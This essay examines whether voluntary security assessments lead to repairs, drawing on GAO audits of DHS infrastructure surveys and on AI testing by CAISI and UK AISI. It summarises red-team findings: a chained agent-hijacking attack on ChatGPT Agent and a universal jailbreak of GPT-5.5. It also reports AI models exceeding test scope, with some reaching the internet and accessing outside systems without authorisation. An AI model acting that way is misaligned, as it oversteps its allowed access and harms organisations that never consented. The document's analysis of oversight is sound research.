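# Do voluntary security assessments lead to fixes? Evidence from critical infrastructure and AI models

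## What a voluntary security assessment is, and the steps from finding to fix

In a security assessment, outsiders examine a facility, network, program or AI model for weaknesses. The assessment is voluntary if the owner may refuse it and has no legal duty to fix what the assessors find. "Owner" here means whoever can make the fix, such as a pipeline's operator, a program's maintainer or an AI model's developer.

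How often such assessments lead to repairs has become a pressing question in AI. In June 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable AI models before release. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates no licensing requirement. Owners of American power plants, pipelines and water systems have had a similar voluntary arrangement for about two decades. Private companies own a large part of this infrastructure, and federal efforts to protect it often depend on whether they are willing and able to take part, spend money and report problems, according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

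Most of the infrastructure programmes belong to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established in 2018, coordinates partnerships with infrastructure owners in 16 sectors and offers them free assessments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits these and other federal programmes for Congress. In AI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same kind of work.

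### Findings and fixes

In 2025 an American infrastructure operator, which CISA does not name, invited the agency to search its network for intruders. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard found none, but they found that an ordinary user account on an office computer could connect directly to the network that holds the control systems, the machines that run physical processes. They also found administrator accounts with the same password on many workstations, and the password was stored in readable text in the scripts that set up the accounts. With the operator's permission, the team used a password from one script to log in to a workstation and moved from there to another. Each of these weaknesses is a finding, meaning a specific problem that the assessors report to the owner. CISA first advised removing the readable passwords and giving each administrator account a unique one. Further down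 its list, it advised making a hardened gateway machine the only way in to the control systems.

A similar AI case from the same summer involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access, learned how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released version. The testers found two weaknesses that they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the two with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The account comes from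 OpenAI itself, but it is specific, and it shows a voluntary arrangement working about as well as anyone could ask.

The technical word for the fix is remediation, but it can mean less than a complete fix. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions. The first includes any act of "mitigating" a weakness. The second requires "neutralization or elimination" of the weakness or of the likelihood that someone exploits it. One of NIST's definitions of *mitigation*, from the same publication as the stricter definition of remediation, covers only a temporary lessening.

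Infrastructure owners need some of this flexibility. A plant that cannot replace an old controller this year may be able to cut it off from the office network. Engineers call such a substitute a compensating control. Under the NIST wording that the software-security group OWASP reproduces in *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix B*, it should give "equivalent or comparable protection". So remediation sensibly covers both removing a weakness and reducing its risk by another measure. But an owner can mark a weakness as dealt with when nobody has tested whether the substitute can be bypassed.

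In AI, the gap between remediating a finding and removing the weakness is even wider. Developers fit their models with safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Closing one jailbreak rarely closes them all. UK AISI's December 2025 trends report found that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get around those of every system they examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Remediating a jailbreak usually makes the next one harder to find, which is useful but less complete than a fix such as changing a password.

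### From consent to a checked fix

Getting from an unknown weakness to a confirmed repair takes six steps, and things go wrong at each one. The owner agrees to an assessment, the assessors find the weakness, the owner receives the report, the owner acts on it, the fix works, and someone checks that it worked.

The owner of a system decides whether to allow a voluntary assessment and what the assessors may access. For its tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, UK AISI received unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Testers with only an ordinary customer's access would have found less in the same time. Owners who volunteer may also be unusual, since an operator that asks CISA to break into its systems, as one did for the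 exercise in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, is probably more worried about security than one that never asks.

Finding the weakness then depends partly on how well the owner collects and keeps logs. At the facility that invited CISA in 2025, workstation logs never reached the central monitoring system and the operator did not keep logs long enough, so the team could not look for every technique it had planned to.

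The report has to reach someone who can act on it before its findings are out of date. The DHS Infrastructure Survey Tool is a voluntary survey of a site's physical security and resilience. The site's owner gets a written report with recommendations and a dashboard of scores. DHS designed the dashboard to compare the site with similar ones and to show how much a given improvement would raise its score. This help is substantial but only advisory.

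In both AI and infrastructure, the owner decides whether to act on the report. When CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said the agreements would spur "voluntary product improvements", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Checking takes two forms. Follow-up means asking the owner, after a set time, what it has done. A retest means examining the system again without relying on the owner's word. Both can be optional. DHS asks users of one of its assessment systems to fill in a questionnaire afterwards, but participation is voluntary, according to the paperwork on OMB.report, a site that republishes federal forms. DHS's *CIS Post-Assessment Questionnaire* (2019) lists a re-assessment of the same service as something an organisation might want next.

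Even when the owner and the tester cooperate, the last step, verifying the fix, can fail. UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of work, found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeded on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, according to The Decoder. But a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

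Modest losses at each step in this chain compound into a large one. Suppose, for example, that 100 weaknesses are spread evenly across a group of facilities, and that a reasonable-looking share gets through each step.

| Step | Share that gets through (invented) | Weaknesses still on course for repair |
|---|---|---|
| The owner agrees to an assessment | 0.5 | 50 |
| The assessors find the weakness | 0.8 | 40 |
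| The report arrives in time to be useful | 0.7 | 28 |
| The owner makes a repair that works | 0.5 | 14 |

Each share applies only to the weaknesses that made it through the previous step, so the share fixed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14. An agency could report any one of the four shares without embarrassment, but 86 of the 100 weaknesses remain.

An agency that surveyed the owners who got their reports in time could truthfully say that half of its findings led to a repair, but that figure would describe only the last row of the example. The example also shows which improvements would help most. Assessors who missed nothing would raise the total from 14 to 17.5. Persuading every owner with a timely report to repair what it describes would raise it to 28, and so would persuading every owner to accept an assessment.

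The last row combines attempting a repair with succeeding at it. If owners attempted repairs on 62.5 per cent of the findings that reached them in time, and 80 per cent of those repairs worked, the result would still be half. An agency that relied on follow-up would then record 17 or 18 repairs, but a retest would show that only 14 had worked. Everyone would believe the other three or four weaknesses were gone, which arguably makes them the worst kind to have.

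A count of repairs doesn't measure how much danger they remove, because some weaknesses are more dangerous than others. Fixing 14 per cent of the weaknesses could remove far more than 14 per cent of the danger if owners repair the most dangerous ones first, or less if the facilities that refuse assessments are also the worst run.

### What programmes count

GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021) distinguishes a federal programme's outputs, the products or services it delivers, from its outcomes, the results it is meant to achieve. This distinction helps to sort the figures that agencies publish. The output of a security assessment is a report to the owner, and the outcome is the removal of a weakness. The ultimate purpose is to reduce risk, so that there are fewer or smaller incidents.

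Agencies tend to publish measures of activity. When CAISI announced its agreements in May 2026, it reported more than 40 completed evaluations, a figure that Gold (2026) repeated for CNN in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. That figure would be the same whether developers had fixed everything or nothing. CISA has sometimes gone further. In its report on the effects of its security goals for infrastructure, which MeriTalk summarised, CISA says that enrolment in its free "cyber hygiene" service rose 201 per cent from 2022, which is also a measure of activity. But it also gives a much more informative measure, of outcomes: owners took about 200 days in 2022 to resolve problems with the encryption on their internet-facing systems, and under 50 days in 2024.

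Agencies prefer to count reports because they already know how many they have sent. To learn what happened next, they need owners to answer a questionnaire or let the assessors back in, and a voluntary programme can compel neither. Changes in risk are even harder to measure. Serious attacks on any one facility are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that risk has fallen, and owners may not report embarrassing incidents. Confidentiality helps to persuade owners to take part, but it also keeps the evidence from outsiders. DHS, for example, holds the results of its infrastructure surveys under a legal protection that limits who may see them.

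Counting outcomes accurately is not enough to determine how much of the improvement the assessments caused. Some owners would have found and fixed the weakness without help. If owners would have made 4 of the 14 repairs in the invented example anyway, the programme caused only 10. GAO uses the term impact evaluation for a study that estimates what would have happened without the programme. For security assessments, this means comparing assessed owners with similar unassessed owners, or owners who received a warning with owners who did not. The figures for the fall from 200 days to 50 don't include such a comparison. Owners may have bought better tools or read alarming news over the same two years, so CISA's service may have contributed less to the change than the timing suggests.

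### Testing before release and testing a running plant

Almost all the long-run evidence comes from assets already in use, whereas an AI model can be assessed before anyone depends on it. When CISA's team found a path from the office network to the control systems, that path had been open to any intruder since it was configured. It stayed open while the team wrote its report and until the owner acted. Delay at any step prolongs the exposure, and the owner generally cannot shut down a water system while engineers rearrange its network.

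The public is not yet exposed to a model that is still inside the developer's own systems. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch, and a late report does not harm the public as long as the launch waits for it. The delay then falls on the developer, who may have customers and competitors to think about. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model during what NIST calls a limited period of access, and gave OpenAI their findings before the public release. Delivering findings before launch is necessary for a fix before launch but does not guarantee one, because a finding that arrives two days before launch leaves little time to fix anything.

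How a system is deployed also affects how it can be fixed. The developer of a hosted product such as ChatGPT Agent can correct it once for every user, which makes a one-day fix possible. A plant operator has to fix its own equipment site by site. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall downloaded copies, so it may only be able to fix the model before release.

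Testing before release also does not replace testing after it. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the two serious weaknesses by attacking the released system, and OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before launch. CAISI's newer agreements cover both stages. A released AI model is much like a running plant in that users are exposed during repairs, so the infrastructure record applies to it more directly than to an unreleased model.

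The period before release also carries some risk, because AI models can now act on computer networks and a test of their hacking skills prompts them to do so. OpenAI disclosed that during a UK AISI evaluation that started in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the agreed scope in some cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of other organisations, which had not agreed to any assessment.

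## Why an owner may leave a known weakness unfixed

An owner who reads an accurate report and does nothing may be careless, or may have calculated that the repair costs more than it saves. A repair costs money, and in a working plant it can mean stopping production. It makes a loss less likely, but a firm that looks only at its own accounts will count only its own share of that loss. When a pipeline shuts down, the drivers and airports that run short of fuel bear much of the loss.

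Let p be the chance of a breach if the owner does nothing, and q the chance after a repair. C is the cost of the repair, A is what a breach would cost the owner, and B is what it would cost everyone else. The owner comes out ahead by repairing when

(p − q) × A > C

and society as a whole comes out ahead when

(p − q) × (A + B) > C.

Any repair worth its cost to the owner is also worth its cost to society, but many repairs are worth the cost only when other people's losses are counted. Suppose a $2 million repair cuts the chance of a breach from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and a breach would cost the owner $20 million and other people $180 million. The repair would reduce the owner's expected loss by 3 per cent of $20 million, or $0.6 million. The owner would be $1.4 million worse off, and so declines to make the repair. Society's expected loss would fall by 3 per cent of $200 million, or $6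 million, which is three times the cost of the repair.

Economists call the $180 million an externality. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that private firms may rationally spend less on cybersecurity than society needs because of externalities, and it singled out critical infrastructure. CISA's free assessments save the owner the cost of finding the weakness but do not change C, so they do not close this spending gap.

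A regulator could get the owner to fix the weakness with an expected penalty of just over $1.4 million, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A regulator who catches one offender in ten would therefore need a fine of more than $14 million. Smaller fines may be enough if inspectors concentrate on firms with bad records, since a firm then also has its good standing to lose. Innes and Sam (2008) credit this argument to the economist Winston Harrington. A subsidy of $1.4 million would work as well as the penalty. So would making the owner pay for more of the damage, although its loss from a breach would have to rise from $20 million to about $67 million.

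A cheap substitute can make the full repair even less attractive to the owner. If a $100,000 filter cut the chance of a breach from 5 per cent to 4, it would save the owner $200,000, so the owner would buy it. The full repair would then save the owner only another $400,000, though it would still save society $4 million. The owner could truthfully report that it had acted on the finding.

### How much security a firm should buy

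Owners also decide how much to spend. The best-known treatment of that question comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their firm has one set of information to protect, faces one threat and makes one decision. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and v is the chance that an attack succeeds, so a firm that spends nothing expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm's net gain is

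[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The gain is largest when one more dollar of spending saves one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of spending brings the chance to zero. They also assume that the firm cares only about its average result, not how widely results vary.

The simplest version sets S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1) / α. Suppose α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000. If every attack would succeed, the firm expects to lose $400,000 and should spend $100,000. That is 25 per cent of its expected loss, the highest share possible in this version. If half of all attacks would succeed, it should spend about $41,000, or 21 per cent of its expected loss. If a quarter or fewer would succeed, it should spend nothing.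 An assessor would be right to report a system that one attack in four can break, but fixing it would cost this firm more than it would save in expected losses.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, across two broad families of such curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In their second family, very exposed systems are very expensive to protect. With the same values of α and L, the firm spends nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7, so an owner may leave the worst weakness in a report unfixed.

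In the $2 million example, the owner's expected loss is 5 per cent of $20 million, or $1 million, so the limit would be about $370,000. Society's expected loss is $10 million, so its limit would be about $3.7 million, which is more than the repair costs.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on AI agents and concludes that an organisation spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. Gordon and Loeb's own result is narrower. They excluded national and public assets and any loss that could be catastrophic, because someone facing ruin cares about more than the average outcome. That exclusion covers much of critical infrastructure and the AI accidents that people worry about most.

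The limit can fail for ordinary losses too. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson kept all the original assumptions and constructed cases in which the best amount to spend approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, that amount approached 100 per cent. He started from curves on which a fixed sum removes the danger completely, as it does with many repairs. But even at 100 per cent, the owner in the example would spend at most $1 million, half the price of the repair.

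Gordon and Loeb's proof also depends on there being no fixed costs, so that a firm can always buy slightly more security, but a plant replacing a controller has to buy a whole one. The attackers in the model also don't react to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as it would lose in a breach.

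*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the 37 per cent rule also assumes that the firm finds the best protective measures for whatever it spends. This assumption matters most for assessments, because few firms know what those measures are and an assessment can identify them. An assessment can therefore lead to repairs without changing anyone's incentives, by revealing a cheap, effective fix that the owner had overlooked.

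### What a written finding does to the owner

An assessment report also changes the owner's legal position, because a victim who sues after a breach can try to show that the owner knew about the weakness. This can lead the owner to fix the weakness or to avoid the assessment. Suppose courts would award victims $50 million if the owner had ignored a written warning, and nothing if the owner did not know. The other figures are as before.

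| What the owner does | Cost of repair | Expected loss from a breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the assessment | $0 | 5% of $20m = $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Accepts it and repairs | $2.0m | 2% of $20m = $0.4m | $2.4m |
| Accepts it and does nothing | $0 | 5% of $70m = $3.5m | $3.5m |

An owner who has received the assessors' report will fix the weakness, but the owner does best by refusing the assessment. Courts can remove this incentive by holding owners responsible for what a careful owner would have found, so that refusing also costs $3.5 million. American law may already favor this approach for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts may treat voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk, as evidence of reasonable practice, and that many leading AI developers may be open to negligence claims.

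Lawyers behave as if written findings are dangerous. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers and security, risk and insurance professionals. According to the FAIR Institute's summary, *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers said they explicitly tried to prevent risk assessment reports that highlighted glaring vulnerabilities, for instance with red labels. Legal privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice from the other side, is unreliable protection. *Privilege Under Fire*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes a court ruling on the reports that Deloitte wrote for the insurer Medibank after a data breach. The court held that Medibank had undercut its claim to confidentiality by saying publicly that it was carrying out Deloitte's recommendations. Such a ruling gives companies a reason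 to keep quiet about their repairs.

AI developers get similar advice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the common legal warning against putting dangers in writing. It proposes requiring documentation, since developers would have good reason to act on dangers recorded where a court could read about them. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted legal protection for those who disclose a risk before there is a remedy for it. They feared that developers and evaluators would otherwise suppress the information. Compulsory records don't help, however, if the owner can refuse outside testing. Protection from lawsuits makes owners more willing to accept a test but removes some of the pressure to act on the results. The confidentiality that DHS gives its survey results probably has both of these effects.

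A repair is also worth less when the report arrives late, because it protects only from the day the owner makes it. The Gordon-Loeb model leaves this out because it is static, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes. If the chances in the example cover the remaining life of a piece of equipment, and the risk is spread evenly over it, a report that arrives halfway through reduces the owner's saving to $0.3 million and society's to $3 million. A report that arrives three quarters of the way through reduces society's saving to $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million repair. AI models change faster than controllers do, and OpenAI acknowledges in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that risks found at one moment may no longer be present in an updated model. A late finding before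 a launch also raises C, because it then includes the cost of postponing the launch.

### The threat of a law

Governments often prefer voluntary schemes backed by a threat over penalties, and economists have studied such schemes mainly in pollution control. In Segerson and Miceli's model (*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, 1997), a regulator offers a polluter an agreement, and if they do not agree, legislation follows with some probability. With a single firm, an agreement that suits both sides always exists, but how much the firm cleans up depends on how likely legislation is. When legislation is likely enough, the firm may clean up as much as society would want, though the model does not guarantee it. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

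The threat of a law can persuade an owner to repair voluntarily only if the law would cost the owner more than the repair, so a law that merely required the same repair would not be enough. The owner in the example loses $1.4 million by repairing voluntarily. If a law would impose rules that cost the owner $5 million, the owner should repair once the chance of that law exceeds 28 per cent.

The threat of legislation is weaker still when the law is years away. Almost all such agreements lack legal force, and *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) assumes that the regulator can respond to a broken promise only by seeking legislation later. The firm complies only if compliance costs less than the future law, discounted for the wait, plus the cost of lobbying against it. A firm that discounts the future heavily may sign with no intention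 of complying, just to delay the law. If the owner in the example values a $5 million burden some years away at $3 million today, the chance of legislation has to reach 47 per cent before complying is worthwhile. In Glachant's model, the voluntary agreement never achieves the best result for society, though it is sometimes better than the law that would pass after lobbying.

An industry-wide threat encourages free-riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units. The regulator wants a total of 16 and threatens a tax if they miss it. If both cut to 8, each earns $96. If one stays at 10 while the other cuts to 6, the free rider earns $100 and the other firm $84, which is still better than the $64 each would earn under the tax. The industry therefore meets its target even though only one firm cuts emissions.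 In security, one firm's extra work doesn't make up for another's inaction, because extra repairs at one plant do nothing for the customers of another, and a safeguard on one company's AI model does not protect users of a rival's.

In two models of AI development, enforced safety commitments can improve outcomes. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers race for dominance and may commit to act safely. These commitments bring socially beneficial outcomes in every version of the short race, provided that peers or an institution punish those who break them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the developer of a general model and a firm that adapts it would both gain if both invested more in safety, but neither will do so alone. A small binding minimum leaves both better off, and both would pay something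 to have it.

### Owners who repair anyway

Owners do not always need to be compelled. A, the owner's own loss, includes customers who leave and contracts that go elsewhere. If a breach would cost the owner in the example another $47 million of business, the repair pays for itself. A government buyer can also make the repair worthwhile before any breach, by refusing to renew a contract worth $1.4 million in profit until the weakness is fixed. Owners may also value goodwill for its own sake, and Dawson and Segerson list it among the reasons firms cut pollution voluntarily. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent fits this pattern, since the company sells the product under its own name.

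Reputation can push an owner to fix a weakness only if outsiders can see whether it was fixed. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* concludes that when buyers cannot judge a product's environmental quality even after buying it, firms need an explicit agreement with monitoring to verify what they do. Similarly, a customer cannot tell whether a supplier has acted on a confidential security report. The supplier has good reason to announce its repairs and little reason to mention weaknesses it left unfixed, so published success stories are a poor guide to how often weaknesses are fixed.

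### What the evidence should look like

If this account is right, owners will make cheap repairs first, such as replacing shared passwords before they reorganize badly arranged networks. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) likewise assumes that firms in general take the measures with the largest benefits first. Owners would put off costly repairs, and would delay longest where outsiders would suffer most of the damage.

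A warning alone should help owners who did not know about a weakness or how cheaply they could fix it. It should do little for owners who knew and had decided against the expense. Deadlines should raise the rate of repair if someone checks them and missing one carries a penalty, but owners can expect no penalty for missing a deadline that nobody checks. If owners promptly make expensive repairs after only a warning letter, cost matters much less than assumed here.

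## What auditors found in voluntary infrastructure programmes

DHS has offered infrastructure owners free security assessments, and auditors have checked what owners did with them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) covers two of these services in fiscal years 2009 to 2011. The data are old, and both services dealt mainly with physical security rather than computers, but the report gives counts for almost every step from asking owners for access to finding out what they changed.

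The lighter service, the security survey, took half a day to a day. A protective security advisor, one of DHS's field representatives, went through more than 1,500 variables with the owner, including fences, lighting and how the site shared information. Argonne National Laboratory turned the answers into scores from 0 to 100, which the owner saw on the dashboard described earlier. In those years the survey gave owners only scores and comparisons, though DHS's current version also includes recommendations.

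The more intensive service, the vulnerability assessment, took up to three days. The team included two National Guard members, and its report listed options for closing the gaps it found. One report suggested more cameras, barriers to stop vehicles entering at speed, and more training for security guards.

### Which sites took part

DHS carried out 2,195 surveys and 655 assessments in the three years. It wanted its advisors to approach the most important sites first, and it keeps a tiered list of them. The top tier consists of sites whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks, and the much larger second tier covers other nationally significant sites.

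DHS could not readily say how many of its surveys and assessments had gone to sites on the list of high-priority sites. GAO used a computer program to match the list against DHS's record of visits. It matched 135 surveys and 44 assessments with confidence, and another 106 surveys and 23 assessments as possibilities. Even counting the possible matches, only 11 per cent of surveys and 10 per cent of assessments had gone to high-priority sites. Matching was difficult because the two databases recorded companies inconsistently. One might have a company on Main Street and the other might have it on East Main Street, under a shorter name, or in a different sector.

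DHS then went through more than 10,000 records by hand and found 674 high-priority sites among 2,128 surveys (about 32 per cent) and 173 among 652 assessments (about 27 per cent). DHS's figures are probably closer to the truth, because automated matching misses sites whose addresses are recorded inconsistently. But they also rely on officials' own knowledge of the sites, which an outsider can't check. An official told GAO that half of all surveys and assessments were supposed to go to high-priority sites. The goal was unwritten, and DHS missed it by either count.

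These percentages measure how DHS spent its effort, not what share of the country's most important sites it reached, which is the number a member of Congress would presumably want. Calculating that share would require the number of sites on the list and a way to exclude repeat visits. GAO suggested that DHS set a target, and gave the example of 500 surveys and assessments a year, which could in principle cover a list of 2,000 sites in four years. DHS agreed with the recommendation but then set goals only for the total number of assessments. It argued that participation was voluntary, that its priorities competed with one another, and that it was moving towards regional studies. These reasons support setting a modest target for coverage, but not going without one.

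Coverage should be much easier to measure in AI, where a small number of developers build the most capable models. A government institute could publish the share of major models it tested before release without disclosing any weaknesses it found.

### Why owners declined

DHS listed 69 owners who had declined a survey between March 2009 and late 2011, compared with more than 2,000 completed surveys. The list may undercount refusals, because DHS officials admitted that advisors did not report them consistently. It also gave no reasons for the refusals, although DHS guidelines from February 2011 told advisors to record them.

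GAO therefore sent a questionnaire to all 83 advisors who had at least a year in the job, and 80 replied. The table shows the share who had "often" or "sometimes" heard each reason from owners who declined.

| Reason the owner gave | Declining a survey | Declining an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or state regulators already inspect the site | 53% | 45% |
| Legal concerns about how DHS would protect the data | 53% | 43% |
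| Knowing about gaps could make the owner liable after an incident | 44% | 41% |
| Company policy | 43% | 38% |
| No time or resources | 35% | 41% |
| A private firm has already assessed the site | 33% | 31% |
| The owner sees little threat | 32% | 22% |
| The security programme is not mature enough to benefit | 9% | 9% |

The figures count advisors who had heard a reason, not owners who held it, so an advisor's answer could rest on a single owner. Owners may also cite regulation or policy when they simply don't want the visit. Still, more than two in five advisors had heard owners cite fear of liability, which is the reason one would expect from the economics of written findings.

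Concern about data was nearly as common as any other. The law protects survey results held by DHS from disclosure, but that does not prevent leaks. In 2011 the DHS inspector general found no high-risk weaknesses in the database holding this information, but warned that insufficient training and other system weaknesses might put the data at risk.

The advisors thought practical benefits mainly attracted owners. Sixty-six per cent called the chance to improve security through a free government service a "great" incentive to accept a survey, and 58 per cent said the same of comparing a site's scores with its sector's. Only 10 per cent said so of patriotic duty. About half the advisors found important sites as likely as others to accept a survey, and the rest were split almost evenly between more likely and less likely.

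The government caused a few of the refusals. DHS officials said that many sites in sectors with their own security regulators, such as chemicals and nuclear power, did not receive the voluntary services for that reason. The low coverage of high-priority sites therefore overstates how many go uninspected.

### How late the results arrived

Under DHS guidelines, advisors had 30 days to deliver survey results. DHS managers expected assessment reports within 60 days but had not put this in writing. GAO checked the delivery dates for fiscal year 2011.

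| Delivery in fiscal year 2011 | Survey results (30 days) | Assessment reports (60 days) |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 139 (24%) | 26 (13%) |
| Late | 344 (60%) | 172 (83%) |
| No usable delivery date | 87 (15%) | 8 (4%) |
| Total due | 570 | 206 |

Even if every survey with no usable date had arrived on time, DHS would have met its deadline for only 40 per cent of surveys. Almost half of the late survey results came at least 30 days after the deadline, and 105 of the 206 assessment reports came more than 60 days after theirs, so those owners waited over four months from the visit.

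DHS gave GAO three explanations for records showing that results were delivered late. Changes to its quality checks had created a backlog of assessment reports, and clearing it could extend delivery times to six months. Advisors delivered results in person to explain them, and had to find a day that suited the owner. Some advisors may also have delivered results on time but recorded the date late or never, though DHS could not estimate how many. The third explanation would mean that delivery was faster than the records showed, but it is hard to reconcile with what owners said. GAO visited ten high-priority sites, nine of which had taken part in a survey or an assessment. One of the nine was still waiting for its assessment report after seven months. Another had received nothing ten months after its survey, and its representative did not know that DHS was supposed to send results.

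One advisor told GAO that the delays created "a big credibility problem for me with my stakeholders". Only 11 of the 80 advisors said lateness undermined the assessments, so most of them either found it tolerable or had other complaints. A late report on a dam or a refinery still has some value, because a physical weakness such as a low fence is likely to still be there four months later.

### What owners said they had done

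DHS began asking owners about improvements in May 2010, soon stopped to revise its questions, and started again in January 2011. Its rules required advisors to go back to a site 180 days after the survey. GAO found that advisors had followed up on 208, or 40 per cent, of the 522 surveys that came due for this follow-up between January and September 2011. DHS officials said that a follow-up needs a willing and available owner, but that they knew of no owner who had refused one.

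Over the same months, the advisors also questioned the owners of 402 sites with older surveys, because DHS wanted to capture as many improvements as it could, whenever the owners had made them. This gave DHS answers from 610 sites in all.

| What the owner reported | Sites | Share of the 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Had completed improvements since the survey | 126 | 21% |
| Had completed them because of the survey | 102 | 17% |
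| Had improvements planned or under way | 250 | 41% |

About one owner in six told DHS that a survey had led to a finished improvement. The 41 per cent with improvements planned or under way may include some of the same owners, and DHS did not ask whether those plans were related to the survey. Depending on the overlap, between 234 and 360 of the 610 owners had neither finished nor planned any improvements.

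The 17 per cent figure probably overstates the programme's effect. Owners gave their answers to the DHS advisors who had offered them a free service and hoped to keep a good relationship with them, and nobody inspected the sites to check. Some owners may have credited the survey out of politeness, or for work they had already budgeted. GAO had no comparison group of similar sites without a survey, so the only evidence of what owners would have done anyway is their own opinion. Of the 126 owners who had finished improvements, 24 said they would have made them without the survey. Two thirds of the sites (402 of 610) had also had more than the standard 180 days to act.

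It may also understate the programme's effect. The survey contained no recommendations, so an owner had to work out from a low score what to change. Six of the ten site representatives GAO interviewed said 180 days was enough for only the most basic improvements, because larger projects have to be budgeted for before work starts. The other four did not comment. DHS also counted the 180 days from the day of the survey, so an owner whose dashboard arrived after 90 days had only half the period left to use it.

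I would not put much weight on how these errors balance out, and the figure is even harder to use because DHS counted sites that made an improvement rather than weaknesses fixed. A site that fixed one of twenty problems counted the same as a site that fixed all twenty. Some improvements also removed no weakness. The most common kinds were changes to physical security and to information sharing, and the second could mean joining a working group. That costs very little, which loosely fits the expectation that owners take the cheap steps first, but DHS recorded no costs.

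The vulnerability assessments would have provided more useful evidence, since they did include recommended changes. DHS had also built a follow-up for them that gave owners 365 days from delivery of the report, which is a fairer test. But the follow-up started only in January 2011, and GAO finished its work before there were any results.

The advisors who ran the programme were more confident that it reduced risk than federal officials were. Among the advisors, 89 per cent called the dashboard moderately or very useful for reducing risk, and 83 per cent said the same of the assessments. In a 2010 DHS survey of officials at the federal agencies responsible for each sector, 42 of 79 answered "don't know" when asked how effective the security surveys were at reducing risk, and 23 rated them good or excellent. Among the sites GAO visited, eight had received results, and six of those had used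 them to support proposals for security improvements. Eight sites are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that an assessment nobody can enforce may still help a security manager make the case to the people who control the budget.

### The questions DHS did not ask

DHS knew that 484 of the 610 owners had not finished any improvement, but it did not know why. Its questionnaire left out cost, the owners' view of the threat, and their reasons for choosing one improvement over another. GAO recommended that DHS consider collecting this information.

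GAO got some answers from its own interviews. One advisor wrote that "there is no requirement for the owner/operator to take action", so owners weigh the risk against the reward, and the cost puts some off. A site representative said that security was one of the most important things to management until budget time. Both remarks are consistent with owners deciding that a fix is not worth the money, but two remarks cannot show how common that is. Without more answers, DHS could not tell whether most owners needed a clearer report or help with the cost.

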